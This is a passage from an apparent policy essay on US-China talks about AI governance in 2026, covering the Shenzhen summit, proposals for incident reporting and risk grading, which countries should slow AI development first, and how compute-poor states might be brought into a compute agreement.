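The governments had planned the next session of the dialogue for November. On November 10, Bessent said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

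A more ambitious agenda came from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It quotes someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that they

- agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which behaviour means that people have seriously lost control of a model
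- settle which incidents a government must report, how fast and in how much detail, and what follows if it doesn't
- give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

The first of these would be a real start on containment levels, because each level needs a trigger that both sides define in the same way. The second goes well beyond a telephone line because it includes consequences for staying silent. 玉渊谭天 argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which has to be built from reports.

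Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account is *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), from the news agency Xinhua. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, and that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

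On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026) because it could harm innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because governments can exchange warnings and testing methods without limiting anything. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the continuing dispute over AI chips and export controls.

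The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the most concrete result, and it is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it does not address how much compute either country may use, and it would be very hard to verify.

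It is unclear whether the promised second session of the dialogue took place. The presidents discussed AI, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention any AI agreement or a session led by Bessent and He. Neither government seems to have published a definition of a serious incident, a reporting deadline or a date for the next round.

### What China wants

Chinese officials' public statements on AI governance have been fairly consistent. On September 28, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese service in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). In November, when a reporter asked about the new American-led supply-chain pact, his colleague Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries shouldn't form closed, exclusive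 circles around it, as China News Service reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

These statements suggest that Beijing would find it easier to discuss limits than Washington does now, but they are weak evidence that it would accept inspectors. A government can endorse "human control" without giving anything up, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. American sceptics would also point out that China could support a UN process for years without opening any data centres to inspectors.

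China's interests depend on what the agreement limits. Freezing both countries' stocks of chips would make the American lead in compute permanent, and China would be foolish to agree without something in return. A cap on the size of each training run treats the two countries more equally, because a company with ten times as many chips still couldn't train a larger model, though it could run far more copies of the permitted one. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably ask for relief from chip controls, and American supporters of those controls would see that as giving up their best leverage.

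玉渊谭天, a Chinese state outlet, describes people who work on US-China cooperation as more optimistic than a few months earlier. The people interviewed for its commentary include a former OpenAI engineer and leading participants in unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. The outlet chose whom to quote and has reasons to present China as the willing partner. Still, it discussed penalties for failing to report an escaped model, which is more specific than anything the two governments have published.

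### Who should slow down first

Trump would keep racing China on AI. The best argument for this is that a lead gives a country choices. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could stop for nearly nine months when they reached a dangerous capability, whereas a country that had fallen behind could only hope that the leader was careful. Anyone who expects China to cheat, or thinks that developers can keep AI under control as they go, has good reason to prefer racing. But this works only if the leader does stop, and a government that saw every slowdown as helping China would find that hardest when China was catching up. The lead could also disappear overnight if someone stole the leading model's weights.

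Amodei would rather begin with the United States and its allies. Congress can order American companies to open their records, and the United States has most of the compute. Pacing development domestically would also test audits and disclosures before rival states had to rely on them. In the stag hunt, legal limits that visibly constrained American companies would raise Beijing's estimate of q. The California state senator Jerry McNerney would begin with his own state. He told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly, but that California could go first and build trust and institutions for others to use.

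But democracies can pace AI development alone only for about as long as their lead lasts. Amodei hopes for a year or two, and says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. If the lead is shorter than that, talks with China would have to succeed before the allied slowdown used it up. Mao's answer about exclusive circles also suggests that Beijing may see an allied agreement on AI as another attempt to contain China, even if its purpose is safety.

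MIRI's draft and Plan A both put the United States and China at the centre from the beginning. Their supporters can argue that neither country will accept a costly slowdown while the other carries on, and that delay makes an agreement harder to verify because more chips go into unregistered data centres every month and China makes more of its own. But the two governments haven't yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident, so a treaty with inspections is a long way off. If they insisted on negotiating the whole treaty first, they could spend years without taking simpler steps.

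The order in which countries join hardly matters for measures that demand little of them. The United States and China could each require companies to report incidents, and their engineers could jointly test monitoring equipment, without either side giving up any capability. These steps would be useful even if the talks failed. The order does matter for a cap that costs companies money and might make a country lose its lead. The United States and its allies could start with a short slowdown on their own, but a long one would require China's participation.

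### States with little compute

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and few large data centres. A compute agreement would ask them to accept inspections and give up the option of developing frontier AI, which they can't yet afford to do. Governments may resist even this seemingly small sacrifice because they remember the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India considered that treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and later built nuclear weapons.

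MIRI's draft would cause the same grievance, since states outside its Executive Council have no vote. Mao's objection to exclusive circles applies here too, although China would be inside this one. 玉渊谭天's third agenda item, letting more countries be heard, is hard to reconcile with a council on which only the United States and China decide.

The United States and China need other states' cooperation more than the distribution of chips suggests. About 80 H100s could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year, so almost any country could host a violation. Some countries with few frontier models, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, also control essential parts of the supply chain and could demand major concessions in return for their cooperation.

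An agreement would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but China claims Taiwan as its own territory and wouldn't sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The IAEA inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under older agreements, although Taiwan hasn't been a member since the 1970s. Inspectors could count chips at TSMC's factories under a similar arrangement.

The usual response to the charge that such agreements exclude some states is to offer those states benefits for joining. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps them use it. MIRI's proposal would let member states use the coalition's computing clusters, and Plan A promises them access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

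Even a small share of compute would be useful. One per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 2,000 each for 100 countries. That is enough for each country to run many copies of a good model for hospitals, schools and research. It is also enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, so if the coalition delivered the chips themselves, it would give each country the means to break the agreement.

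Remote access avoids that problem because the chips stay in data centres that inspectors already monitor, but it leaves the user dependent on whoever controls the data centre. Foreign customers saw this in June 2026, when US restrictions took two leading models offline. A state that had given up building its own AI would want stronger protection for its access than a contract.

The IAEA has addressed a similar fear about nuclear fuel by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Members can buy from it if their normal supply fails for reasons outside their control. An AI agreement could set aside a reserve of compute in a neutral country, under rules that neither the United States nor China could suspend alone. The site would need the same containment as any other site that held the same models.

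Promises of future wealth are less convincing. In 2009 rich countries set a goal of providing $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first reached it in 2022. Plan A's benefits would arrive over more than a decade and depend on companies that the recipients can't tax. A government with little compute would be wise to ask for access from the day it signs and a vote on any later change to the limits.
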